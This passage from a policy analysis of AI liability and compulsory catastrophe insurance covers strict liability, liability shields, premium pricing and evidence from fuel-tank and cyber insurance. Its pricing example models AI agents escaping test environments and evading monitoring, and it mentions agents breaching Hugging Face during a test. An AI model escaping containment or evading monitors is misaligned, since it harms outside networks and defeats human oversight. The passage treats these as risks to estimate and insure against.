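Strict liability still requires proof that the developer's system caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect that causation can generally be proved, unlike with climate change, where no one can trace a particular flood to one company's emissions. They are probably right about a computer break-in that leaves logs. Causation would be harder to prove if several companies' AI agents caused a market crash by reacting to one another, and Trout doubts that developers would be liable for many harms of this kind unless the law changed.

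Liability cannot address some harms at all. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI-generated misinformation in an election, which is unlikely to lead to a successful claim. Another example is a laboratory that publishes details of its model, which helps its rivals catch up and so pushes everyone to take less care. An insurance requirement would not prevent either harm, which is one reason Weil wants other policies alongside liability.

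Long delays between harmful behaviour and the resulting claims are also a problem. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when insurers could no longer use premiums to change the behaviour that had harmed those workers. The same problem could arise if an AI agent introduced a flaw into widely used software and nobody noticed for years.

Misuse raises the question of whether a developer should pay for someone else's crime. An attacker can't buy insurance for a deliberate attack, and Trout accepts that insurers will never replace the police. But failing to prevent the attack can still be an insurable accident for the developer. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. Because the nuclear rule depends on inadequate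 security, it doesn't show that a developer with excellent safeguards should pay.

The Legal Priorities Project went further in a statement to the US Senate, according to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The project recommended strict liability when someone uses AI to attack critical infrastructure or to cause harm with certain high-risk weapons. Strict liability would also apply to malicious use of stolen models and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

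Open-weight models would be especially hard to insure. After release, neither the developer nor the insurer can monitor how people use them, withdraw them or stop people from removing their safeguards. The insurer would have to price every future use of the model on the day of its release. For the most capable models, strict liability and compulsory insurance could therefore amount to a ban on open release. People who think those models are too dangerous to publish would welcome this, but people who value open research would see it as the main drawback of the requirements. Limiting the rule to critical AI occurrences, or to models with dangerous capabilities, would at least spare smaller open models.

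### The cost to victims and to useful activity

Geistfeld argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. For example, if a delivery robot breaks the leg of someone with health insurance, strict liability may make the robot company's liability insurer cover an injury that the health policy already covers. People pay for both policies because companies pass the cost of liability insurance on in their prices. He concludes that strict liability leaves people worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra insurance cost.

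This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, where many of the losses may have no other insurance and additional safety would be worth much more. The objection would apply to strict liability for every chatbot error, but Trout's proposal would largely avoid it by leaving everyday accidents under the existing rules.

Strict liability could also discourage useful activity. A careful developer would have to pay for accidents under strict liability but not under negligence, so it may release fewer models. Some of that reduction would be desirable if competition is leading developers to release models too quickly, as Trout suspects. But developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, which he gives as a reason to keep premiums affordable.

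Weil and Arnold worry least about excessive litigation when the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, and most in fields such as healthcare, where injuries are common even when everyone takes proper care. This is a good reason to begin with catastrophic harm to strangers. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) likewise recommends strict liability for only a subset of AI harms, and suggests easing the rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars.

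Developers might also move abroad. They would still owe damages for harming people in a country with strict rules, but a court there might find no assets to seize. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

### What the law says now

US tort law is mostly state law, and no settled rule covers harm by AI agents. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his research, says that current law requires provable negligence. Other lawyers are testing broader theories. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case described by the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death and bring claims under both negligence and strict liability. Because the son used ChatGPT himself, the case may do little to clarify what developers owe to people who don't use their products.

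Anat Lior, a legal scholar, says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that experts are divided between product liability, negligence and strict liability. She favours strict liability but acknowledges that it isn't currently popular. An insurer selling a policy today has to guess which view the courts will adopt.

The European Union is moving towards strict liability for defective software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show that the product was defective, although courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the freight company in the example could not.

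A separate AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

### What a liability shield would do

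A liability shield protects a company from some lawsuits, often in return for following approved standards. Ball, for example, proposes protecting developers in a private governance scheme from claims over users' misuse. Suppose the freight company's state has strict liability, but a shield blocks nine out of ten claims against certified developers. Expected claims fall from $8 million to $0.8 million a year. The monitoring tool now saves the developer only $0.4 million in premiums, so the developer no longer pays $3 million for it.

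The state could still require a $20 billion policy, but the developer's certificate would block most claims, so the policy would be cheap and victims could rarely claim on it. The insurer would care a great deal about whether the developer kept its certificate and would have much less reason to check whether the model was safe.

Weil and Arnold say that granting immunity in return for light requirements, such as transparency and outside verification, would be historically unusual. It would also greatly reduce the incentive to take any precaution that the standards don't mention, which matters because nobody yet knows what the best precautions are. Developers already get some benefit from following good standards, because they can use their compliance as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case.

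An insurance requirement might even lead insurers to lobby for a liability shield, because they would save money if legislators limited their customers' liability. Trout takes this concern seriously, but cites a study of US tort reform that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had a large influence.

A narrower liability shield would weaken the insurance requirement less. Legislators could protect developers from minor claims by their own customers, who can negotiate terms or choose another product, and leave developers fully liable for catastrophic harm to strangers. Victims of that harm could then still bring claims for the compulsory insurance to cover. If the shield also blocked claims for catastrophic misuse, the insurance would pay nothing for the attacks that most worry many supporters of the requirement.

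## Who would have to insure, for how much and in what form

Once developers are liable, legislators still have to decide which of them must insure, from what date, against which harms and for how much. They also have to decide what counts as insurance. Getting any of these wrong can leave victims unpaid, even if the rest of the statute is sound.

### Which developers

Most proposals identify frontier developers by computing power, money or both. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model state bill on strict liability, which would cover general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The summary lists no duty to insure, but an insurance statute could use the same definition. Anthropic's proposed safety rules would cover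 developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An Illinois bill described in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* sets its threshold at $100 million in computing costs.

The choice of test matters because the developers with the least revenue are often the least able to pay for an accident. A revenue test would miss a laboratory that had raised $3 billion, spent $1.5 billion a year on research and sold nothing. Anthropic's alternative test of research spending would catch it. A computing threshold probably would too, and the laboratory would know before training whether it had to insure. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so someone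 would have to keep revising the threshold. A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger, but the results arrive only after the developer has trained the model. A statute could use computing power to decide who must insure and capability tests to decide how much cover they need.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, propose a stricter criterion, requiring financial security only where an activity could cause serious damage and bankrupt whoever is liable. They were responding to a European Parliament resolution calling for compulsory liability insurance for operators of "high-risk" AI systems. The "high-risk" label is a poor guide to whether liability could bankrupt an operator. For example, the EU's proposed AI Act classed software that screens job applicants as high-risk because it can lead to unfair treatment, but such software is unlikely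 to bankrupt the company using it.

Faure and Li also want only one party to have to insure each activity, because several policies for the same event waste money. Car insurance works this way in Europe. The policy covers the vehicle, the victim claims from the vehicle's insurer, and the insurer can then recover money from anyone else at fault, such as a software supplier. In the Future of Life Institute's bill, all the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full loss from any of them. An insurance statute could keep that rule and require only the developer in control of the model to buy the policy.

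The duty to insure should probably extend to parent companies. Otherwise, a rich technology group could put its models in a subsidiary with few assets, and victims might have trouble reaching the group's money.

### When the duty starts

A duty to insure that begins at public release would not cover harm done during training, testing or internal use. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, did so during a test. EU rules on storing carbon dioxide underground offer a better model. Faure and Li explain that an applicant must show that its financial security will be in force before injection begins. An equivalent rule for AI would require proof of cover before a training run that crosses the computing threshold.

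Weil would have insurers write one-year policies on the developer as a whole, so a developer wouldn't need a new policy for every model. Ordinary updates would fall under the existing policy. The insurer would reassess the risk for a new frontier training run, a move to open weights, or capabilities beyond those it had evaluated. Weil compares this with workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer sets a premium from the employer's estimated payroll and corrects it at the end of the year.

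One-year policies fit open-weight models badly. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from an open-weight model, including versions modified by others, for five years after release. If a developer published a model in January 2028 with a policy that ran until that December, four years of liability would remain when the policy ended. By then the developer might have closed or stopped buying insurance. A statute could require developers to arrange all five years of cover before publishing a model.

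### Which harms, and which exclusions to bar

The Future of Life Institute counts harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which has a lower threshold for casualties, the government could ask a court to block a model if it posed a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The bill doesn't use this threshold to define insured harm, but legislators could adapt it to do so.

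Any such threshold gives insurers something to dispute. If strict liability began at $1 billion, an insurer facing a $1.01 billion claim would have reason to argue that the damage was only $990 million. The Future of Life Institute reduces one version of this problem by adding up harm over any 12-month period, so ten $150 million incidents would count together. The required policy should also cover whatever the developer owes below the threshold under ordinary negligence law. Otherwise, victims of a $900 million accident could win in court but find that the compulsory insurance didn't apply.

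Exclusions matter even more. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. He would bar insurers from excluding infrastructure failure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and systemic harm from the widespread use of AI agents. War is a harder case because a foreign government could steal a model and use it to attack a power grid, which an insurer would probably call an act of war. Legislators would have to bar the war exclusion or accept that the policy won't pay for such an attack.

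Limits on individual claims can have the same effect as an exclusion. Trout notes that policies often cap the payout for one underlying error well below the annual limit. If a statute required $2 billion of annual cover but allowed a $100 million limit per claim, the victims of one catastrophe could share only $100 million. The required minimum should therefore apply to each event.

Insurers can also refuse to pay when the policyholder breaks the contract. If a developer promises to monitor its agents and then switches the monitoring off to save money, the insurer could reject the resulting claims under many policies. Faure and Li recommend the rule that Europe uses for cars, under which victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the insurer can't refuse to pay them because the policyholder broke the contract. The insurer would pay the victims first and then try to recover the money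 from the developer. This would also give the insurer more reason to check that the monitoring was still on.

### Claims that arrive years later

Most liability policies are either occurrence or claims-made. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, no matter how late the victim claims. A claims-made policy pays for claims made during the policy year, provided the events behind them happened after a start date set in the contract.

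Suppose an AI agent introduces a flaw into hospital software in 2027. The software destroys patient records in 2030, and the hospitals trace the flaw to the developer and sue in 2033. With occurrence cover, the developer's 2030 insurer pays. With claims-made cover, the 2033 insurer pays, but only if the developer still buys insurance and the policy reaches back to 2027. If the developer closed in 2031, there is no 2033 policy and the hospitals may get nothing.

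A company that closes can buy tail cover, which extends the time for reporting claims under its last policy. A bankrupt developer is unlikely to spend its remaining money that way, so a statute could require occurrence cover or make developers pay for tail cover in advance. Tail cover should last until victims can no longer sue. The Future of Life Institute's bill gives them six years from discovering the injury, which in this example would run until 2036.

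Occurrence cover is safer for victims, but insurers like it less. An insurer that sold it for 2030 would have to keep capital available for years without knowing how much it would owe, so it would charge more or offer a lower limit. Legislators who insist on occurrence cover may have to accept a smaller minimum amount.

### Two mandates compared

Trout contrasts a mandate that he expects to achieve little with one that he supports.

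| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Which harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum policy limit | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophic risks |
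| Who can provide cover | Almost any insurer, including pure captives | Insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |
| Expected market | Several insurers compete | A mutual or a pool of insurers covers the whole industry |

The broad mandate would be easy to introduce because insurers already sell policies of roughly this size. Trout expects them to compete for customers, put little effort into assessing catastrophic risk and wait to see what claims come in. Even if the law barred them from excluding catastrophes, a $100 million limit wouldn't justify much research. An industry insider told him that insurers might at best form a working group, and at worst give the task to someone who is already busy. The largest developers would insure themselves through their captive insurers.

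The narrow mandate would require cover that insurers don't ordinarily sell. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover for about 6–10% of the limit a year, compared with the 0.05–0.5% typical of cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. At 6–10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford if any insurer offered it.

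Trout wants legislators to use that shortage to create a specialised insurer. Legislators would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint underwriting association (a pool in which several insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone) if the developers didn't. Developers should prefer the mutual, because it would return any surplus to them and probably charge less. The plan is plausible, since the US nuclear industry has both a mutual and an insurers' pool. But Trout's prices and the $500 million figure come from private conversations in 2025, and no legislature has tested whether the threat would work on AI companies.

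### What the minimum amount changes

Trout's $2 billion is well below what he thinks private insurers could provide. The largest single policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies combine several policies, which is how he arrives at his $20 billion ceiling. All US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, which also backs their policies for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure.

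The minimum amount of insurance required can determine whether a developer pays for a precaution. Suppose the insurance pays out before the developer does, and the premium rises and falls with expected claims. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion of its own and a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident. A $0.3 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| Required cover | Yearly saving from halving the risk | Does the developer buy the $0.3bn precaution? |
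|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25bn | No |
| $0.1bn | $0.2505bn | No |
| $2bn | $0.26bn | No |
| $10bn | $0.30bn | It breaks even |
| $20bn | $0.35bn | Yes |

The premium alone therefore wouldn't persuade this developer under either of Trout's mandates. A $2 billion policy adds only $10 million a year to the saving. With $20 billion of cover, the developer would take the precaution, but it would still reject a precaution that cost $1 billion and halved the risk, even though society would gain $2.5 billion a year from it. That second precaution would be worthwhile for the developer only with $150 billion of cover, more than seven times the most that Trout estimates insurers could provide.

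If the premium ignores safety, the saving is $0.25 billion in every row and the developer never buys the precaution. The result is worse for smaller accidents, where insurance can remove the saving entirely. Suppose an accident would cost $15 billion and a similar precaution would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $75 million a year. If an insurer pays the whole loss and charges the same premium with or without the precaution, the precaution saves the developer nothing.

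An insurer can avoid this by refusing to cover a developer that doesn't take the precaution. The developer then has to weigh $0.3 billion against losing its legal right to operate, so even a $2 billion policy could change its decision. Trout's narrow mandate depends much more on this power to refuse cover than on the extra money at stake.

Legislators can also choose when the policy pays. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that starts only after the developer has used up its own assets. In the $500 billion accident, the total at stake would still be $70 billion, so the incentives in the table would stay the same. In the $15 billion accident, the developer would pay everything itself and so keep its full incentive to be careful. But after a catastrophe, victims might have to wait for a bankruptcy court to establish that the developer's money was gone. The insurer would also have little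 reason to care about accidents the developer could afford.

### Whether developers can already pay

Trout tested whether developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability from an accident in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while smaller laboratories such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. It was unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI could, because both would have needed to raise money from investors whom the accident might have alarmed. He concluded that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, was not the industry's main distortion.

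Both companies are much larger now. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking to raise that amount at that valuation.

| | Trout's 2025 figures | Late 2026 |
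|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | About $2bn | More than $65bn |
| $20bn as a share of that revenue | Ten years' worth | Less than four months' worth |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300bn | About $1.4tn sought |
| $20bn as a share of that valuation | 6.7% | 1.4% |

The funding OpenAI wants to raise would exceed the whole $20 billion liability. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October, which is expected to be the largest stock market debut ever, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Both companies now probably pass Trout's test, which strengthens his conclusion about the leading developers.

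These figures may still overstate what victims could collect. Developers spend huge sums on computing, so their revenue isn't all available to pay victims. Allen cites a report that Anthropic was considering using investors' money for future legal settlements, which suggests that even a fast-growing company may not want to pay them from income. A valuation is also least reliable after a catastrophe. If an OpenAI model caused $20 billion of damage, customers might leave and a court might order OpenAI to withdraw the model, just when it needed to sell shares to pay claims.

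Whether Faure and Li's insolvency criterion supports an insurance requirement also depends on the size of the accident. A $500 billion loss is more than a third of the valuation that OpenAI is seeking, and investors wouldn't value the company that highly after such a loss. The criterion therefore supports requiring even the richest laboratories to insure against catastrophic harm, but not against a $20 billion liability, which they could pay. It supports requiring smaller laboratories to insure against both.

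### Policies, bonds and captives

The forms of financial security differ in who loses money after an accident and who has a reason to inspect beforehand.

| Form | Who pays the victims | Who bears the loss in the end | Who has a reason to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | The insurer | The insurer, above any deductible | The insurer |
| Surety bond | The company that issued the bond, if the developer doesn't pay | The developer, or the issuer if the developer is insolvent | The issuer, mainly to check the developer's finances |
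| Letter of credit | The bank | The developer, or the bank if the developer is insolvent | The bank, mainly to check finances and collateral |
| Self-insurance | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the developer |
| Pure captive | The developer's own insurance company | The developer | Nobody outside, unless a reinsurer shares the risk |

A bank that issues a $20 billion letter of credit for a rich developer wants to know whether the developer can repay it. If the developer has pledged $20 billion of government bonds as collateral, the bank has almost no reason to ask how the developer tests its models. Victims would be paid, but nobody would have inspected the developer's safety practices.

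Faure and Li think a statute should accept many forms of financial security. They say that international conventions requiring such security never limit it to insurance, and that companies facing new or highly technical risks often use other arrangements. BP, for example, had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid for a huge amount of damage from its own resources. Faure and Li also warn that accepting only insurance would let insurers decide which AI systems may operate. Allen illustrates how strong that kind of control can be with an example from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off access to tanker insurance and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian crude oil.

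Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with pure captives, because they do little to counter overconfidence, the race for market share or the neglect of shared safety research. If a developer's managers underestimate a danger, their own insurance subsidiary is unlikely to overrule them. He also argues that captives would help the largest companies satisfy the requirement while smaller rivals struggled to find cover. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain business from a ban on captives, although he says the company didn't fund his research.

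In the earlier example, a captive would add money only if its capital were new. If the developer moves $20 billion of its existing $50 billion into a captive, it still has only $50 billion at stake. The precaution then saves it $0.25 billion a year, which is too little to justify the cost, so the developer skips it. If shareholders put in a new $20 billion, the amount at stake rises to $70 billion and the saving to $0.35 billion, as it would with an outside insurer. The incentive works without anyone verifying the precaution, because the developer already knows whether it has taken it.

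A well-funded captive can therefore solve the judgment-proof problem up to the amount it holds, but it is a poor remedy if the developer has misjudged the risk. BP, for example, could pay for the damage from its oil spill, but its wealth hadn't prevented the spill.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Faure and Li are mostly concerned with insolvency and Trout with inspection. A statute could require $20 billion of security, accept new ring-fenced money for $18 billion of it, and require an outside insurer to cover the other $2 billion and pay its share of every claim. The full amount would be available to victims, and the insurer would have enough at stake to make inspection worthwhile. Nobody has tried this for AI, and $2 billion is still more than Trout thinks the ordinary market would offer.

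### When cover lapses or nobody will sell it

If a developer misses a premium payment, or an insurer cancels the policy after a bad inspection, the statute could keep the insurer liable until, say, 60 days after it notifies the regulator. That would give the developer time to find another insurer or safely stop the activity that needs cover.

The penalty for operating without insurance has to be worse for a developer than paying the premium. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on reporting AI risks, limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A developer facing a $120 million premium would save money by paying a $1 million fine instead. Losing the right to train or run large models would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

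Weil argues that if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. This is reasonable if its rivals can buy cover, because the problem then probably lies with that company. But if insurers refuse everyone, the cause may be a lack of data or capital, and the requirement stops careful and careless developers alike. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory. Faure and Li would introduce a duty to insure only once enough cover is available, though they would also accept other kinds of security, which makes this condition easier to meet.

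A joint underwriting association could provide cover of last resort. Alternatively, if all insurers withdraw, the regulator could temporarily let every developer hold ring-fenced money instead of insurance, while still requiring an outside inspection. If this exception were permanent, developers might have little reason to help create a mutual insurer.

Some victims would need help even if every developer were insured. Faure and Li suggest a guarantee fund for cases where an AI system clearly caused the damage but nobody can establish which one. The same fund could pay people harmed by a developer that had let its cover lapse.

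## How insurers would assess, price and reduce the risk

An insurance requirement makes developers safer only if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one and act on the difference. Suppose a developer applies for a policy with a $100 million deductible and a $2 billion limit, the smallest limit that Trout's narrow mandate would allow. The figures for this policy are invented.

### From application to loss estimate

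The developer would first tell the insurer what it does. Weil suggests that, before any loss, an insurer could observe how much computing went into the model, how it performed in capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys it. The insurer would also ask about past incidents, but it couldn't rely on the developer's answers alone. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the questionnaires cyber insurers have long used often miss how a company has set up safeguards such as encryption.

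The insurer therefore checks the answers. Weil would let it hire specialists or pay an independent firm. The evaluators would then answer to the insurer, which loses money if they are wrong. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that experts can cheaply red-team a working AI system, meaning they attack it to find its weaknesses. Nobody could do that with a nuclear reactor. Red-teaming shows whether an attack works, but the insurer still has to estimate how often someone will try it.

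Insurers usually make such estimates from records. If three in every 1,000 similar warehouses burned down last year, that rate is a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk to another. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the insurer needs a causal model, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates each one separately. Trout notes that insurers already model hurricane damage using physics, pandemics using models of disease spread, and cyberattacks using maps of computer networks.

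Suppose the developer runs 200 high-risk tests of AI agents a year, and the agent tries to leave its test environment in 5% of them, or ten a year. Containment fails in 2% of attempts, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. The chance that an agent escapes in a given year and nobody stops it in time is therefore about 2% (200 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02). Red-teamers could stage escapes to measure how often containment and monitoring fail. Insurers could also use this calculation to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. For example, monitoring that missed only one escape in twenty would halve it.

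The weakness of this method is that errors multiply too. If the last three figures are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of eight. The steps may also fail together. An agent able to defeat containment may also be good at evading monitoring, in which case the estimate of one escape in ten is too optimistic.

A causal model also can't include an accident that nobody has imagined. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well at pricing dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, and badly at pricing those they hadn't thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the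 price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats, which seems cheap compared with discovering them through claims.

### The premium

The premium has four parts:

premium = expected loss + uncertainty charge + capital charge + expenses

The expected loss is the chance of each accident multiplied by what the insurer would pay. Suppose the insurer's causal models produce three scenarios.

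| Scenario | Yearly chance | Total harm | Insurer pays | Expected yearly claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test and damages outside networks | 2% | $600m | $500m | $10m |
| Criminals use the model to shut down a power grid | 0.5% | $10bn | $2bn | $10m |
| Thieves steal the model and cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | $500bn | $2bn | $2m |

Expected claims come to $22 million a year. The insurer doesn't fully trust its estimates, so it prices the policy as if each accident were twice as likely, which adds $22 million. It must also keep $2 billion ready to pay a claim. If its investors want 5% a year more than safe bonds pay, holding that capital costs $100 million a year. Evaluators, engineers, lawyers and brokers cost $16 million.

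| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $22m |
| Uncertainty charge | $22m |
| Capital charge | $100m |
| Expenses | $16m |
| Total | $160m |

The total premium is 8% of the policy limit, which is within the 6–10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for smaller catastrophe policies. Only about a seventh of the premium pays for expected claims. If the developer halved all three risks, the first two charges would fall by $11 million each and the premium would drop to $138 million. The capital charge would stay the same, because the insurer could still lose $2 billion. An insurer that used the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, could charge less for that capital, and safety would then affect a larger share of the premium.

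The developer could also lower its premium without making anything safer. If it gave evaluators better access and the insurer cut the uncertainty charge to $5 million as a result, the premium would fall by $17 million. Weil regards this charge as a tax on opacity, and expects it to push developers towards better evaluations and monitoring. That is probably right, although some developers may prefer to pay the extra $17 million a year to protect their secrets.

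### The policy year

The insurer attaches conditions to the policy, which might require the developer to keep agent monitoring on, protect the model against theft and allow unannounced inspections. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* groups an insurer's tools into cost-sharing (such as deductibles), risk-based prices and direct oversight. It also warns that policyholders may favour safeguards that are easy to display over those that reduce the danger. For example, a developer could meet a red-teaming requirement by testing only obvious attacks. This is partly why the insurer needs its own testers.

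The insurer keeps monitoring the developer through the year because the insurer's money remains at risk. Suppose in June the developer finishes a large training run and the new model is much better at hacking. This triggers a new underwriting review, in which the insurer repeats the evaluations and doubles its estimate of the yearly chance of the power-grid attack to 1%. Expected claims rise to $32 million, the uncertainty charge rises by the same amount, and the yearly premium rises to $180 million. The insurer could also refuse to cover the new model until the developer adds safeguards.

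In October an agent escapes and causes $600 million of damage. The insurer investigates, the developer pays the first $100 million, and the insurer pays the rest. Legal costs would matter in a larger claim, because under some policies they come out of the same limit that pays victims. If lawyers spent $100 million contesting the power-grid claim, only $1.9 billion would remain for people who had lost far more. A statute could require insurers to pay legal costs separately.

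At renewal, the insurer has to decide whether the escape was bad luck or evidence that its 2% estimate was too low. If it raises the estimate to 6%, the premium becomes $220 million. The developer can argue for a lower premium by showing that it has fixed the cause.

### Evidence from fuel tanks and factories

Some of the clearest evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from filling stations. In the late 1980s, US regulators required owners of underground fuel tanks to carry at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, regardless of its condition, and fuel taxes supplied most of the funds' money. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners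 there had to buy private insurance.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the change, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbours. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

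The premiums gave owners a reason to replace or close old tanks. One insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved over $5,300 (in present value) in premiums over 30 years. In 1997, another insurer refused to cover bare-steel tanks from 1975.

The result can't be due to careful owners choosing private insurance, because owners preferred the subsidised fund wherever one existed. Michigan also had slightly older tanks than its neighbours and expected a larger cleanup problem. Some owners may have hidden leaks, but owners in all three states faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report one.

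The study compares private insurance with a flat-fee public fund, not with having no insurance, so it supports risk-based pricing more than it supports insurance in general. Tank insurers also knew what made a tank safe and could check its age and material, but nobody has a comparable list of things to check for frontier models.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to comparing insurance with ordinary regulation. It finds that insurance can lead firms to take the right level of care with fuel tanks even when fines after a leak and safety rules backed by fines don't. Small firms escape fines for leaks through bankruptcy, and firms ignore the safety rules. This matters less for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a few, very visible companies to watch.

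Evidence from China is more mixed. Shenzhen required makers of circuit boards and electroplated goods to buy pollution liability insurance. *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026) compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city without the requirement. The requirement reduced environmental violations by 0.48 per firm a year, or 72%, even though only about half of the firms obeyed it.

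Uninsured firms improved as well, apparently because they expected their record to affect the premiums they would eventually pay. Insurance itself seems to have slightly weakened the improvement. In an earlier version of the study, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang found that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, and suspected moral hazard. If AI developers respond as the uninsured firms did, they might improve before they buy any cover, as long as they expect insurers to find out about their past incidents.

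Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, used the staggered start dates of Chinese pollution insurance policies and found that firms put less effort into treating water pollution once the policies applied. By contrast, *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* finds that a pilot begun in 2008 encouraged listed companies to become greener. This result is weaker evidence that insurance prevented harm, because "green transformation" is a much looser measure than water treatment or legal violations.

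Trout attributes the conflicting results of the environmental studies to the size of the accidents. He concludes that insurance sometimes makes frequent, minor pollution worse but tends to reduce catastrophic pollution, which he takes to include leaking tanks. But the average leak cost only $125,000 to clean up. A leak of that size could ruin a small filling station, but it is very different from an accident that could ruin OpenAI.

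### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also covers complicated software that changes quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure.

They blame missing data first. Companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so early cyber insurance policies mainly covered data breaches. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to predict a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

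Insurers also struggled to measure a customer's security. They mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company often got no discount for improving its defences. Better inspections were possible, but brokers and customers disliked them, and an insurer that insisted on them could lose business to a less demanding competitor. Insurers lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked best. Lawyers made this worse by encouraging secrecy, which sometimes kept even insurers' own claims files from recording which safeguards had been in place.

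Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same problems and respond with symbolic safeguards that reduce lawsuits more than accidents. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data. For other AI risks, they want governments to make companies report incidents. They think reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed insurers would collect the data.

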